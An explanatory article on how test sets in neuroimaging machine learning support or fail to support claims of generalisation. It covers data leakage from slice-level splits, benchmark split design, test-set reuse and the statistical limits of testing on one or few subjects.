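# Single-subject and small-cohort test sets as evidence of generalisation in neuroimaging machine learning

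## What a test set measures

Machine learning in neuroimaging fits statistical models to brain scans so that the models can perform a task on new scans, such as outlining a tumour, separating patients from healthy volunteers, tracing the brain's wiring, or working out from brain activity what a person was hearing. Researchers test a model by running it on scans that were not used to fit it and comparing the output with a reference answer, then publish the resulting score. The test scans often come from a few dozen people, sometimes from a handful, and sometimes from one. Whether the score supports a claim about people in general, as readers tend to assume, depends on who was tested and on which of several possible claims the reader has in mind.

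Most of the scans come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A structural MRI scan is a still, three-dimensional picture of anatomy, built from small boxes called voxels. Different scanner settings, called sequences (commonly T1, T2 and FLAIR), make different tissues bright. Functional MRI (fMRI) captures a whole volume every second or two for several minutes and records changes in blood oxygen, which lag the activity of nearby neurons by some seconds. Diffusion MRI measures how freely water moves in each direction. Water moves more easily along a nerve fibre than across it, so the measurements indicate which way the fibres run. Tractography software joins those directions from voxel to voxel into streamlines, which are reconstructed paths through the white matter.

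### Training, validation and test sets

*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes its definitions from a 1996 textbook by Brian Ripley. The training set is used to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to choose settings such as the number of hidden units in a neural network, and the test set only to measure the finished model's performance.

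The term "validation" causes confusion because in medical research it has long meant the final check of a finished tool, which engineers call testing. Walston and colleagues give the example of a 2016 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on detecting diabetic eye disease, which used "tuning set" for what engineers call the validation set and "validation set" for the test set. A group that later tried to reproduce the work switched back to the engineers' terms and had to explain the change. So "validated on 40 patients" can mean that researchers used data from those patients to test the finished model or to help develop it, and only the methods section will show which.

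A model needs to be scored on data it was not trained on, because a flexible enough model can memorise its training data. The standard demonstration is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, classified 100% of its training pictures correctly in both cases. On the test pictures it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones, so only the test score showed whether it had learned anything useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if such networks could in effect express only simple rules, they would have had a high training error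 on the random labels. A brain-imaging study with a few hundred scans gives a network of that size far less to memorise.

The validation score is better evidence, but it is still biased upward. Suppose a team tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Some of that setting's lead is probably luck that will not carry over to new data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore count any data used to pick settings or decide when to stop training as development data, whatever a paper calls them. The same applies to a test set that a team has looked at between revisions of its model. Once test data have influenced the model by any route, which is called leakage, the test score no longer measures performance on unseen data.

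### Accuracy and the Dice score

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. If a test set has 30 patients and 20 healthy volunteers, and the model labels 27 of the patients and 14 of the volunteers correctly, its accuracy is 41/50, or 82%. Some researchers prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each class, because it gives small classes the same weight as large ones. In this example, balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 70%, or 80%.

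For segmentation, where the model marks a region of the image, the usual score is the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times |\text{predicted} \cap \text{reference}|}{|\text{predicted}| + |\text{reference}|}$$

If an expert outlines a lesion of 1,000 voxels and the model marks 800 voxels, 720 of them inside the outline, the Dice score is 2 × 720 / (800 + 1,000) = 0.80. Voxel-by-voxel accuracy would be a poor substitute, because in a brain of a million voxels, a model that marks no lesion gets 99.9% of the voxels right but has a Dice score of 0.

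*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers calculate a Dice score for each case and then average over cases, whereas accuracy exists only for a group. This difference matters a lot when the test set is small. Testing a segmentation model on one person gives a score such as 0.87, which looks just like an average over a hundred people, while a diagnostic model tested on one person has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, which nobody would publish.

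### One trained model, or the procedure that made it

"How good is the method?" is an ambiguous question. It may refer to the trained model, one particular set of fitted parameters that a hospital could install. Or it may refer to the learning procedure, the recipe that turned a training set into that model and would have turned a different training set into a different model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the two quantities as

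$$\mathrm{Err}_{XY} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f(X_{n+1}),\, Y_{n+1}) \,\big|\, (X,Y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\big].$$

Here $(X,Y)$ is the training set, $\hat f$ is the model fitted to it, $(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ is a new case from the same source, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ is the expected error of this trained model. $\mathrm{Err}$ is the average of $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ over all training sets of the same size that the researchers might have drawn.

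If five laboratories each used the same code to train a model on their own hundred volunteers, the models' true accuracies might be 71%, 78%, 80%, 83% and 88%. A researcher comparing two network designs wants the average, 80%, because it describes the training procedure. A clinic that has installed the first laboratory's model needs to know the accuracy of that model, which is 71%.

A single held-out test set estimates how well one trained model performs. It doesn't show how much the result would change with another training set, however many test subjects are added. Cross-validation (splitting the data repeatedly, so that each part takes a turn as test data) involves fitting several models, and usually none of them is the one the researchers finally keep. Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, the cross-validation estimate is closer to $\mathrm{Err}$,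 the average error across possible training sets, than to $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$, the error of the model fitted to the actual training set. If the linear model is correct and the noise is normally distributed, then once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and residuals and coefficients are independent in that setting. A cross-validation score from a second dataset with the same inputs and fresh outcomes would therefore be just as informative about this particular model's error.

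The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, though earlier statisticians had noticed that the two quantities were only weakly linked in practice. André and colleagues also treat them as "distinct problems", and study only trained models because those are the ones used clinically. Imaging researchers often do not say which of the two they mean.

### Voxels inside scans, scans inside people

Brain-imaging data are nested. A site scans many people, each person may have several scans, each scan contains slices, and each slice contains voxels. Software can generate hundreds of thousands of streamlines from one diffusion scan, and an fMRI session may contain hundreds of trials, each a single presentation of a picture or sound. This nesting makes the size of a test set easy to misjudge. At one-millimetre resolution, 100,000 voxels make up less than a tenth of an adult brain, so a test set of that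 size may come from only one person.

Voxels from one person's scan share the same anatomy, scanner and head movement. If a model does badly on some of them because the person has unusually large ventricles, it will probably do badly on neighbouring voxels for the same reason. Under Baygin and colleagues' counting rule, 600 short stretches of EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Repeated measurements don't increase the number of people, but they do add some information. The amount depends on how alike one person's data are, and can be calculated with a variance formula.

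What counts as a unit depends on the claim. A test set of a thousand people scanned at three hospitals has a thousand units for a claim about new patients at those hospitals, but only three for a claim about a fourth hospital, because the unit is then the hospital.

### Four things that "it generalises" can mean

According to Baygin and colleagues, whatever will be new when someone uses the model should also be new in the test. In brain imaging, four main things can be new.

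| Claim | What must be new in the test set | What training and test data may share |
|---|---|---|
| It works on new data from the same person | The recording session, or the stimulus | The person |
| It works on a new person in the same study | The person, with all of that person's data | Scanner, protocol, way of recruiting |
| It works at a new site or on a new scanner | The site or scanner, with everyone scanned there | The kind of people scanned |
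| It works in a new population | The population from which the people come | The measurements and the task |

A test set from the same person as the training data measures whether a model generalises to new recordings from that person. This is a modest claim, but it is enough for some uses. A speech decoder for one paralysed patient, for example, only has to keep working for that patient. *LibriBrain* (2025) is a dataset of more than 50 hours of magnetoencephalography (magnetic recordings of brain activity) from one listener. It takes all its test data from a separate day, because recordings from a single day share features that a decoder in real use could not rely on. A test set can also measure generalisation to new stimuli. In *AVID* (2026), an fMRI dataset on mental imagery that people form from sounds, the main split keeps all responses to a given stimulus on one side, so it tests a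 model on new stimuli from participants it has already seen. A separate baseline tests generalisation to new people by leaving one participant out of training.

To test whether a model generalises to a new person, every scan, slice and trial from a test subject must stay out of the training set. The checklist for journal reviewers in *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022) requires data to be split by patient when a patient has more than one image. This rule is easy to break by splitting at random. *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026), on detecting early Parkinson's disease from fMRI, uses three splits, the first of which randomly assigns individual slices to training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. Slices from one subject can then appear in all three sets, and a network can score well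 by recognising the subject. Repeating such a split many times gives a stable score, but, as Baygin and colleagues note, that score does not measure performance on new people.

*Neuroprobe* (2025), a benchmark of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, provides a separate split for each of these first two claims. Researchers can test a model within one film-watching session, on another session from the same person, or on other people. In the last case, they train on one session from one subject and test on everyone else.

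A test set from a new site or scanner measures whether a model still works outside the setting it was trained in. Scanners differ in hardware and settings, and hospitals differ in whom they scan. The fMRI study *Generalizability of machine learning for classification of schizophrenia* reports an accuracy of 0.73 in cross-validation at one site. At a second site, with a different scanner, accuracy was 0.55, not significantly better than chance. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers adapted the procedure using additional unlabelled scans, but that is a different test because the model had been adjusted. To test properly whether a model generalises to new sites, researchers hold out whole sites. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) does this with ABIDE I, a collection of autism scans from 17 sites, by putting everyone from a site into the same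 fold.

More recent models have not made the problem go away. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, gave eight sets of image features, four of them from large pretrained medical-imaging models, about as easy a task as brain MRI offers: name the sequence that produced the scan. They kept the features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. When training and test patients came from the same dataset, average balanced accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.97. When they trained on 16 datasets and tested on a seventeenth, it fell to between 0.44 and 0.72. Both experiments used new patients. (A new dataset usually brings a new disease and age range along with new scanners, so one can't blame the scanners alone.)

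A second cohort may come from a population that differs from the first in age, ancestry, income, country, or how ill people had to be to enrol. *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* describes a strict test of this kind. The researchers fitted a model linking brain measures to symptoms in ABCD, a large American study of children, and applied the fitted weights unchanged to Generation R, a Dutch cohort. The model did not generalise to the Dutch cohort.

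A large test set can still represent a narrow population. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* uses data from nearly 50,000 people in three cohorts, the Human Connectome Project (76% white), ABCD (73%) and UK Biobank (95%). People who live near a research scanner also tend to be urban or suburban and better off. A random split of UK Biobank could put thousands of people in the test set and give a very precise score, but that score would measure performance on people like those who volunteer for UK Biobank.

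## How brain-imaging benchmarks divide people into training and test sets

Most researchers who train models on brain scans use public data that others collected. Sometimes the publishers divide the scans into training and test sets before anyone trains on them. This a priori split lets different teams test on the same people, so a gap between two published scores can't come from one team having had easier test subjects. Some publishers release the test scans with their labels (the reference answers), while others withhold the labels and do the scoring themselves. Many datasets have no predefined split.

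### Public labels and hidden labels

Public labels let anyone score a model on a test set, which is convenient, but only self-restraint stops a team from checking that score after every change to its model. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 24,726 MRI slices from 20 sources for *MM-NeuroOnco*, a public benchmark that tests whether AI models that take both images and text can diagnose brain tumours. They drew 1,000 images for the test set. Drawing images instead of patients can put the same patient in both the training and test sets. This matters most for the team's own model, which they fine-tuned on their dataset. After fine-tuning, it answered 51.4% of the diagnosis questions correctly, 27 percentage points more than before, but if patients overlap, part of that gain could come from training on the same tumours.

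fastMRI is a well-known dataset with hidden labels. An MRI scanner records frequency measurements, which software converts into an image, and taking fewer measurements shortens the scan. The task is to produce the full image from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements. Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues (2018), in *fastMRI*, assigned each volume at random to one of six sets: training, validation, two test sets and two sets reserved for later competitions. (The test and competition sets come in pairs because some of the data imitate a scanner with a single receiver coil.) They kept the true images for the test sets, and teams upload their reconstructions to a public leaderboard for scoring.

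Zbontar and colleagues divide the dataset's 1,594 knee scans into 973 for training, 199 for validation, 118 and 108 for two test sets, and 104 and 92 for two competition sets. The brain part has 6,970 scans from 11 scanners at five clinical locations. The knee scans are of two types, 798 of one and 796 of the other, which suggests that nearly every patient had both. If so, and if each scan was assigned to a set at random, independently of the patient's other scan, about 17% of patients would have one scan in the training set and the other in a test set. It is unclear how much this would help a model, since one type of image is not the correct output for the other, but both show the same knee. Zbontar and colleagues state that each of a further 10,000 brain examinations, released only as processed images, comes from a different person, and that none of these people appear in the raw brain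 data.

The Medical Segmentation Decathlon may have put images of the same person in both a training set and a test set. *A large annotated medical image dataset* (Simpson, Antonelli and colleagues, 2019) describes its ten tasks, for which anyone can download labelled training images and unlabelled test images. Two of the tasks concern the brain. The tumour task has 750 scans from 19 institutions. The hippocampus task uses scans of 195 people, 90 healthy and 105 with a psychotic disorder. The overview table lists 394 images for this task, but the index file lists 390, with 260 for training and 130 for testing. Since 390 is twice 195 and the index file describes the task as "Left and right hippocampus segmentation", each person probably supplied two images, one from each side of the brain. If the organisers then divided the images without regard to the person, about 87 of the 195 people would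 have one hippocampus in the training set and the other in the test set. The 130 test images could come from as few as 65 people.

The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS) has a stricter procedure. *A Simple yet Effective Framework for Pre-treatment and Post-treatment Glioma Segmentation* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that took second place in the 2025 glioma task. Teams received 1,251 labelled cases from 1,133 patients before treatment, and 1,621 from 731 patients after it. Since 34 patients belong to both groups, the training data cover 1,830 people. An online leaderboard scores each team's output on a validation set with hidden labels, and teams can use those scores to choose between models. For the final ranking, teams submit the model itself, and the organisers run it on test scans the teams never see, so they can't tune anything to those scans.

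A test set can be hidden and still not represent new hospitals. *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation -- Metastases (BraTS-METS) 2025 Lighthouse Challenge* (2025) lists the source of every case in a sister task on tumours that have spread to the brain. The task has 1,296 training cases, 179 validation cases and 303 test cases. The University of California San Diego supplied 213 of the test cases (70%) and half of the training cases, and every other institution in the test set also supplied training cases. The blind test therefore measures how well a model does on new cases from hospitals represented in its training data. One institution's 46 cases all went into the validation set, so the validation leaderboard was a harder test of generalisation to new hospitals than the final ranking.

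### Making a test set at home

Researchers divide the labelled scans themselves when a dataset has no predefined split, or when the organisers have withheld the test labels and closed the competition. Yang (2020), in *Research on Deep Learning-Based Semantic Segmentation Algorithms for Subcortical Brain Structures*, split two small datasets often used for outlining brain structures. The Internet Brain Segmentation Repository (IBSR) has one expert-labelled scan from each of 18 people. Yang used the last two, IBSR_17 and IBSR_18, as a fixed test set and divided the other 16 three times into 14 for training and two for validation.

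MRBrainS18 comes from a 2018 competition whose organisers released seven labelled cases. On this dataset, Yang tested each task on one person, using case 14 for segmentation from T1 scans alone and case 070 for segmentation from T1 plus a second sequence. The thesis reports scores for both tasks, but they don't show what the second sequence adds, because the person changed along with the input. The change could matter quite a lot, as case 070 is one of two cases in the dataset with an infarct (an area of tissue killed by a blocked blood supply) and case 14 has none.

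Yang also lists case 14 as the validation case in one of the three training runs for the T1 task, although the thesis describes the test set as separate. This may be a typing error. If it isn't, Yang used the test person's scan to monitor training in that run.

The thesis reports each score as a mean and standard deviation over three training runs. The three resulting models segmented the same test scans, so on MRBrainS18 the standard deviation is calculated from three segmentations of one brain. It shows how much the result depends on the choice of training cases, and would be small even for a procedure that gives stable results on case 14 but fails on most other people. A reader used to seeing "0.85 ± 0.02" for a group of patients could easily mistake it for variation between patients.

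Yang used the same partitions for every network in a given task, so comparisons within the thesis are fair in that respect. Comparisons with another laboratory's scores are less reliable, because there are 153 ways to choose two test scans from the 18 in IBSR, and the other laboratory may have chosen a different pair. Suppose a model would get a Dice score of 0.90 on twelve of the IBSR brains and 0.80 on the other six. A team that tests it on two of the easier brains will report 0.90. If a rival model is 0.03 better on every brain, but its makers test on two of the harder ones, they will report 0.83, and the better model will look 0.07 worse.

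The training data also differ, because one team can train on scans that another keeps for testing. Teams may also segment different structures. The IBSR labels cover 36 structures, counting left and right separately. Yang merged the two sides, kept 11 larger structures and left out small ones such as the amygdala. Small structures tend to get lower Dice scores, because a one-voxel error at the edge removes a larger share of the overlap. A team that kept them would therefore probably report a lower average for an equally good model.

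Even within BraTS, the choice of test cases can affect scores more than the choice of model. Qu and colleagues' method achieved a Dice score for the surgical cavity of 0.691 on the post-treatment cases of the validation leaderboard and 0.871 on the blind test set. The blind set also includes pre-treatment patients, who have no cavity, and a model probably receives a perfect score on these cases if it marks none. On the leaderboard, the method beat the baseline by 0.04, less than a quarter of the difference between its scores on the two test sets.

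When teams split a dataset in their own ways, their results will remain incomparable unless someone publishes a standard split and other teams adopt it. Some benchmarks don't have enough people to divide. The ISMRM 2015 tractography phantom is a single simulated brain, and the Natural Scenes Dataset has only a few people, each scanned many times, so its users usually hold out pictures instead of people.

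### One person on both sides of the split

When researchers make their own split, the most damaging mistake is to divide slices instead of people. Suppose each person supplies 100 slices, and 70% of all slices are randomly assigned to the training set. The chance that a given person contributes nothing to training is 0.3^100, or effectively zero. Even with only ten slices each, it would be about six in a million. So every person in the test set is also in the training set, and the network can classify a test slice correctly by recognising the person's head instead of the disease.

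*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, a 2026 study of early Parkinson's disease, shows how much the split can affect accuracy. It used fMRI scans of 20 people with early signs of the disease and 20 healthy volunteers, cut into several thousand slices. When the slices were split at random, four networks of very different sizes and a combination of two of them all reached about 99% accuracy or higher. When the split was by person instead, with 32 people in the training set, four in the validation set and four in the test set, accuracy fell to between 58.4% and 67.2%. Guessing would give about 50%.

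The drop shows that most of the 99% was spurious, but 67% may not be the true figure either, because it was measured on four people. The best network was a small one called MobileNet. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 81.2% when the researcher repeated the subject-level split and picked the division with the highest test accuracy. Across the repeated splits, its accuracy ranged from the high 50s to just over 80%, with a mean in the mid-60s. The abstract's "60–81%" therefore combines an ordinary split with one chosen for its result. The study also concludes that small networks generalise better than large ones when data are scarce. This may be true, but the evidence is weak, because MobileNet led the next-best single network by about four points on the ordinary split, which tested four people.

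Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They trained three networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy volunteers using slices of structural MRI, with five-fold cross-validation. In one version they kept all of a person's slices in the same fold, and in the other they mixed the slices across folds. They also gave 200 people random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the three networks.

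| Dataset | People | Split by subject | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS, Alzheimer's, ten small random draws | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row matters most because it shows that a network can score 95% on meaningless labels. A slice-level score of 95% on real labels is therefore no evidence that the network has found signs of disease. Cutting the OASIS sample from 200 people to 34 lowered the score with the correct split, as expected, but slightly raised the average score with leakage. A small dataset with leakage can therefore look better than a large one without it. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly even with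 the correct split. Better-tuned networks would have scored higher with that split, which would have made the gap between the two scores smaller.

Yagis and colleagues also found nine published studies with clear leakage of this kind, reporting accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. One had reported 96.25% on 200 people from OASIS. With the same people and a similar network, they got about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by subject. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a similar attempt to reproduce an fMRI classifier with published accuracies of up to 99.99%. Splitting by subject gave much lower accuracies, and splitting by slice raised the median only to 84%, so leakage may not fully explain the published results. The same leakage can occur when recordings are divided by time. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational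 EEG*, a network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease with 99.8% accuracy when the researchers split EEG segments without regard to whose they were.

### Sessions and trials

Brain decoding uses a model to work out from brain activity what a person was seeing or doing. When a decoding study puts data from the same person in both the training and test sets, it usually divides the data by trial or scanning run. *Evaluation of Task fMRI Decoding With Deep Learning* (2021) compares three ways of dividing the same data. Five people who spoke Korean and Chinese each completed six runs of 40 pictures of mammals or tools, for 1,200 trials in all. Four kinds of classifier predicted from the fMRI data whether a person was looking at a mammal or a tool, so chance accuracy was 50%.

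When the researchers trained on three people, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth, the best classifier scored 51.1%, which is not significantly above chance. When they divided the data by run, so that the same people appeared in both the training and test sets, the best score was 64.0%. Dividing individual trials at random raised it to 75.1%, probably because trials from the same run resemble each other, since a person's position and state of mind change less within a run than between runs.

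The researchers treat the middle figure as the "authentic" accuracy. They argue that brains differ so much in how they respond that data from three people can't train a classifier to work on a fourth, and that someone studying a rare group can't recruit hundreds more people. They call the overlap of people between training and test data "light" leakage, as opposed to "heavy" leakage such as tuning a model on the test data.

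The 64% score is a valid measure of how well the classifier can read new runs from people it was trained on. But the researchers also say that it detected responses "common to the subjects", and only the split that gave 51% tests this. With five people, that test is weak, so it doesn't show that common responses don't exist either. The same pictures also seem to recur from run to run, so even the 64% may partly reflect recognition of particular pictures rather than of mammals and tools in general.

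### Relatives, duplicates and choices made on the test subjects

Splitting by subject doesn't remove every link between the training and test sets. Brain structure is partly heritable, so a model might do better on someone whose twin was in the training set. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this and several other kinds of leakage in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They predicted age, score on a reasoning test, and attention problems from connectomes, which here are tables of how closely activity in each pair of 268 brain regions rises and falls together. The connectomes came from four datasets of young people, each with roughly 400 to 8,000 participants.

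Ignoring family ties when dividing people into training and test sets made almost no difference. In the Human Connectome Project's development sample, the correlation between predicted and true values did not change for age or reasoning and rose by 0.02 for attention problems, but most participants had no relatives in the data. When the researchers kept only 563 pairs of twins from the ABCD study, the correlation rose by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two measures. These effects are small, but the models were simple and linear, and the researchers expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise more.

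Duplicate participants inflated the results more. When 20% of the participants in the development sample appeared twice, as can happen if someone treats repeat scans as new people, the correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.04 for age.

The worst leak came from choosing the model's inputs before setting aside a test set. With 268 regions there are 35,778 pairs, and researchers commonly keep only the few per cent most strongly related to the trait. Among so many pairs, some will be related to it by chance in any group of people. If researchers select pairs using everyone's data, they keep those whose chance relation also holds in the test subjects, which makes the model's predictions for those subjects look more accurate than they should. For attention problems, this raised the correlation from 0.01, or no predictive power, to 0.48. For age, where the correlation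 without the leak was already 0.80, it added just 0.03. Leakage inflates results most when the true effect is weak, which is a problem for psychiatry, where true effects tend to be weak. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a study on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people that had been cited 254 times. The journal retracted it after a reanalysis without this leak found no predictive power.

Leakage can lower a model's scores as well as raise them. Removing the influence of variables such as age and sex using everyone's data, instead of the training data alone, lowered the correlation by up to 0.09. The effects of leakage also varied more in small samples. Ignoring family ties changed the correlation for reasoning in ABCD by between −0.34 and +0.25 in samples of 100 people, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 in samples of 400. Much of that variation is probably noise from dividing a small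 sample differently.

Leakage also occurs when researchers use test subjects' scores to choose a model's settings or to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. The best-case split in the Parkinson's study is a variant in which the researcher selected the people to suit the model.

The same person can also appear in more than one dataset. The Decathlon's 750 tumour scans are a subset of the BraTS data from 2016 and 2017, so a team that trains on those BraTS releases and tests on the Decathlon may be testing on its own training patients. Five of the seven MRBrainS18 cases, including case 14, come from the earlier MRBrainS13 dataset. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) audited a public benchmark for such overlap and found 26 images of tissue that also appeared in public training data, and only nine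 with no detected match.

### How a test set wears out

A test set with none of these faults can still lose its value with repeated use. Even if each team looks at its test score only once, information about the test subjects leaks into later models when researchers read each other's results and build on the highest-scoring methods.

Some arithmetic shows why this is worse for small test sets. Suppose 100 models are equally good, and that each has its own luck with each test subject, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in Dice score. Averaging over $n$ subjects reduces the standard deviation to $0.05/\sqrt{n}$. The best of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected lead over its true score is

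$$2.5 \times \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

This lead is about 0.013 with 100 test subjects, 0.04 with ten, and 0.09 with two, as in Yang's IBSR test set. Real models resemble one another, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller than the number of models, which makes the lead smaller. But published improvements in segmentation are often only 0.01 or 0.02.

Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a related problem in statistical testing in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*. Using data from the Human Connectome Project, they tested whether the thickness of each of 68 areas of cortex was related to each of 182 behavioural measures, which took 12,376 tests. When they corrected for all of these tests, two relationships were significant. They then treated each behavioural measure as a separate study and corrected only for its own 68 tests,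 as researchers normally do. This gave 30 or 44 significant results, depending on the method of correction, even though no individual researcher would have done anything wrong by current standards. Model test scores aren't significance tests, but they have the same problem because nobody counts the earlier attempts.

Evidence from machine-learning competitions is mixed. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that overfitting to shared test sets has mattered less than expected. When researchers collected new test pictures for ImageNet, a photograph collection used in thousands of papers, the models kept nearly the same ranking. On Kaggle, a competition website, rankings on the public leaderboard were a good guide to rankings on private data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) cites the same ImageNet experiment as a sign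 of overfitting, because every model's accuracy dropped on the new pictures. The two readings are partly compatible, since a ranking can survive even if all the scores are too high. However, accuracy may also have dropped because the new pictures were harder.

Neither reading settles much for brain imaging, where test sets are much smaller than ImageNet's usual 50,000 pictures. Thompson and colleagues note that repeated use does seem to cause overfitting on smaller datasets. The muscle-ultrasound team saw this in its own competition entry, when corrections that had improved the public leaderboard score failed on the private data. The team estimated that a public gain of 0.003, with noise of 0.005 to 0.008, has only a 0.6 to 0.7 probability of reflecting a real improvement.

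Something similar may have happened in BraTS. Qu and colleagues chose their pre-treatment model because it raised two leaderboard scores by 0.016 and 0.014 over a standard network. After the competition they divided the official training data by patient, trained both versions again, and tested them on 274 pre-treatment cases from 240 people. This time the chosen version did no better than the standard one. Either result could be the lucky one, and the second test used models with less training data. Their post-treatment model held up much better. It beat the baseline on the leaderboard and again on 315 new cases, by 0.042 in average Dice score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.057. (The interval treats the cases as independent, though they come from 137 people, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.)

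Organisers can slow overfitting to a reused test set by revealing less about how entries score. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) describes an algorithm called the Ladder, which updates a team's public score only when a new entry is significantly better than the last. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, which is when brain imaging most needs it. A simpler remedy is to score each finished method once on data that nobody outside the organising team has seen, as BraTS does for its final ranking. This isn't possible with IBSR, because every label is public and researchers can choose the two test brains for each new paper after seeing the results on all 18.

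## What a test on one person can establish

A team can avoid every fault described so far and still test on one person. Suppose it picks a volunteer at random before training, doesn't use that person's scan until the model is finished, and then gets a Dice score of 0.87. This is a fair measurement of how well the model works on that volunteer. How far the score may be from the average for everyone else depends on how much scores vary between people, which a test on one person can't measure.

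### Variation between people and within a person

Statisticians usually write each score as a sum of three parts. If $Y_{ij}$ is the model's score on measurement $j$ of person $i$, then

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the trained model's average score over the population, and $b_i$ is how far person $i$'s own long-run average lies above or below it. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is noise that changes from one scan of that person to the next, for example because the head is at a slightly different angle. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the between-subject variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the noise within a person. If a test covers $k$ people with $m$ measurements each, and the person effects and noise terms are all independent, the variance of the average score is

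$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}.$$

With one person, $k = 1$, and extra measurements shrink only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's Dice score is 0.08 between people and 0.04 between repeat scans of the same person. The table gives the standard deviation of the average score, which is roughly how far a test result typically lies from $\mu$.

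| People | Scans of each | Total scans | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.009 |

In this example, a hundred scans of one person provide about as much information as 1.25 scans of different people. The formula overstates the precision gained from testing on more voxels or streamlines, because errors in neighbouring ones are correlated, so even the second term shrinks more slowly than $1/m$.

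*Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019) uses the same model to plan psychology and neuroscience experiments, and estimates both kinds of variation from real data. In one experiment, 38 people responded to a target after a cue that pointed to the right place or the wrong one. A wrong cue slowed them by 51 milliseconds on average. The standard deviation of this slowing was 151 milliseconds within a person and 41 between people. Unlimited trials on one person would therefore measure that person's slowing perfectly but still typically miss the population average by 41 milliseconds, which is most of the effect. Testing two people with only 20 trials each would give a slightly smaller typical error, about 38 milliseconds.

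In all eight of Baker and colleagues' datasets, within-person variance was larger than between-subject variance, so going from a few trials to a few dozen often helped a lot. But the benefit levels off as the total variance approaches the between-subject variance, which more trials can't reduce.

A single-subject study can't estimate the variance between people. The standard formula sums the squared differences between each person's score and the group average, then divides by the number of people minus one. With one person, this is zero divided by zero. FMRIB, Oxford's brain-imaging research centre, gives the same formula for combining fMRI results across people, and notes that using the variation between subjects makes a result relevant to the population they came from. A Dice score of 0.87 on one person could come from a model that scores 0.87 on everybody, or from one that averages 0.70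 and was tested on an easy brain.

An error bar calculated from one person's voxels or trials does not cover variation between people. Fries and Maris (2021) make the equivalent point about animal research in *What to do if N is two?* If a team records 60 neurons from one monkey and 40 from another and runs a statistical test on all 100, the result applies to the neurons of those two monkeys. It would apply to monkeys in general only if the team averaged within each animal and then ran the test across animals.

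With two animals, that test has very little power. Suppose the recorded neurons in both animals fire at 10 spikes a second in one condition, and the first animal's rate doubles in the other. The average increase is significant only if the second animal's rate rises by between about 85% and 115%. If it triples, the result is not significant, because the size of the effect differs too much between the two animals.

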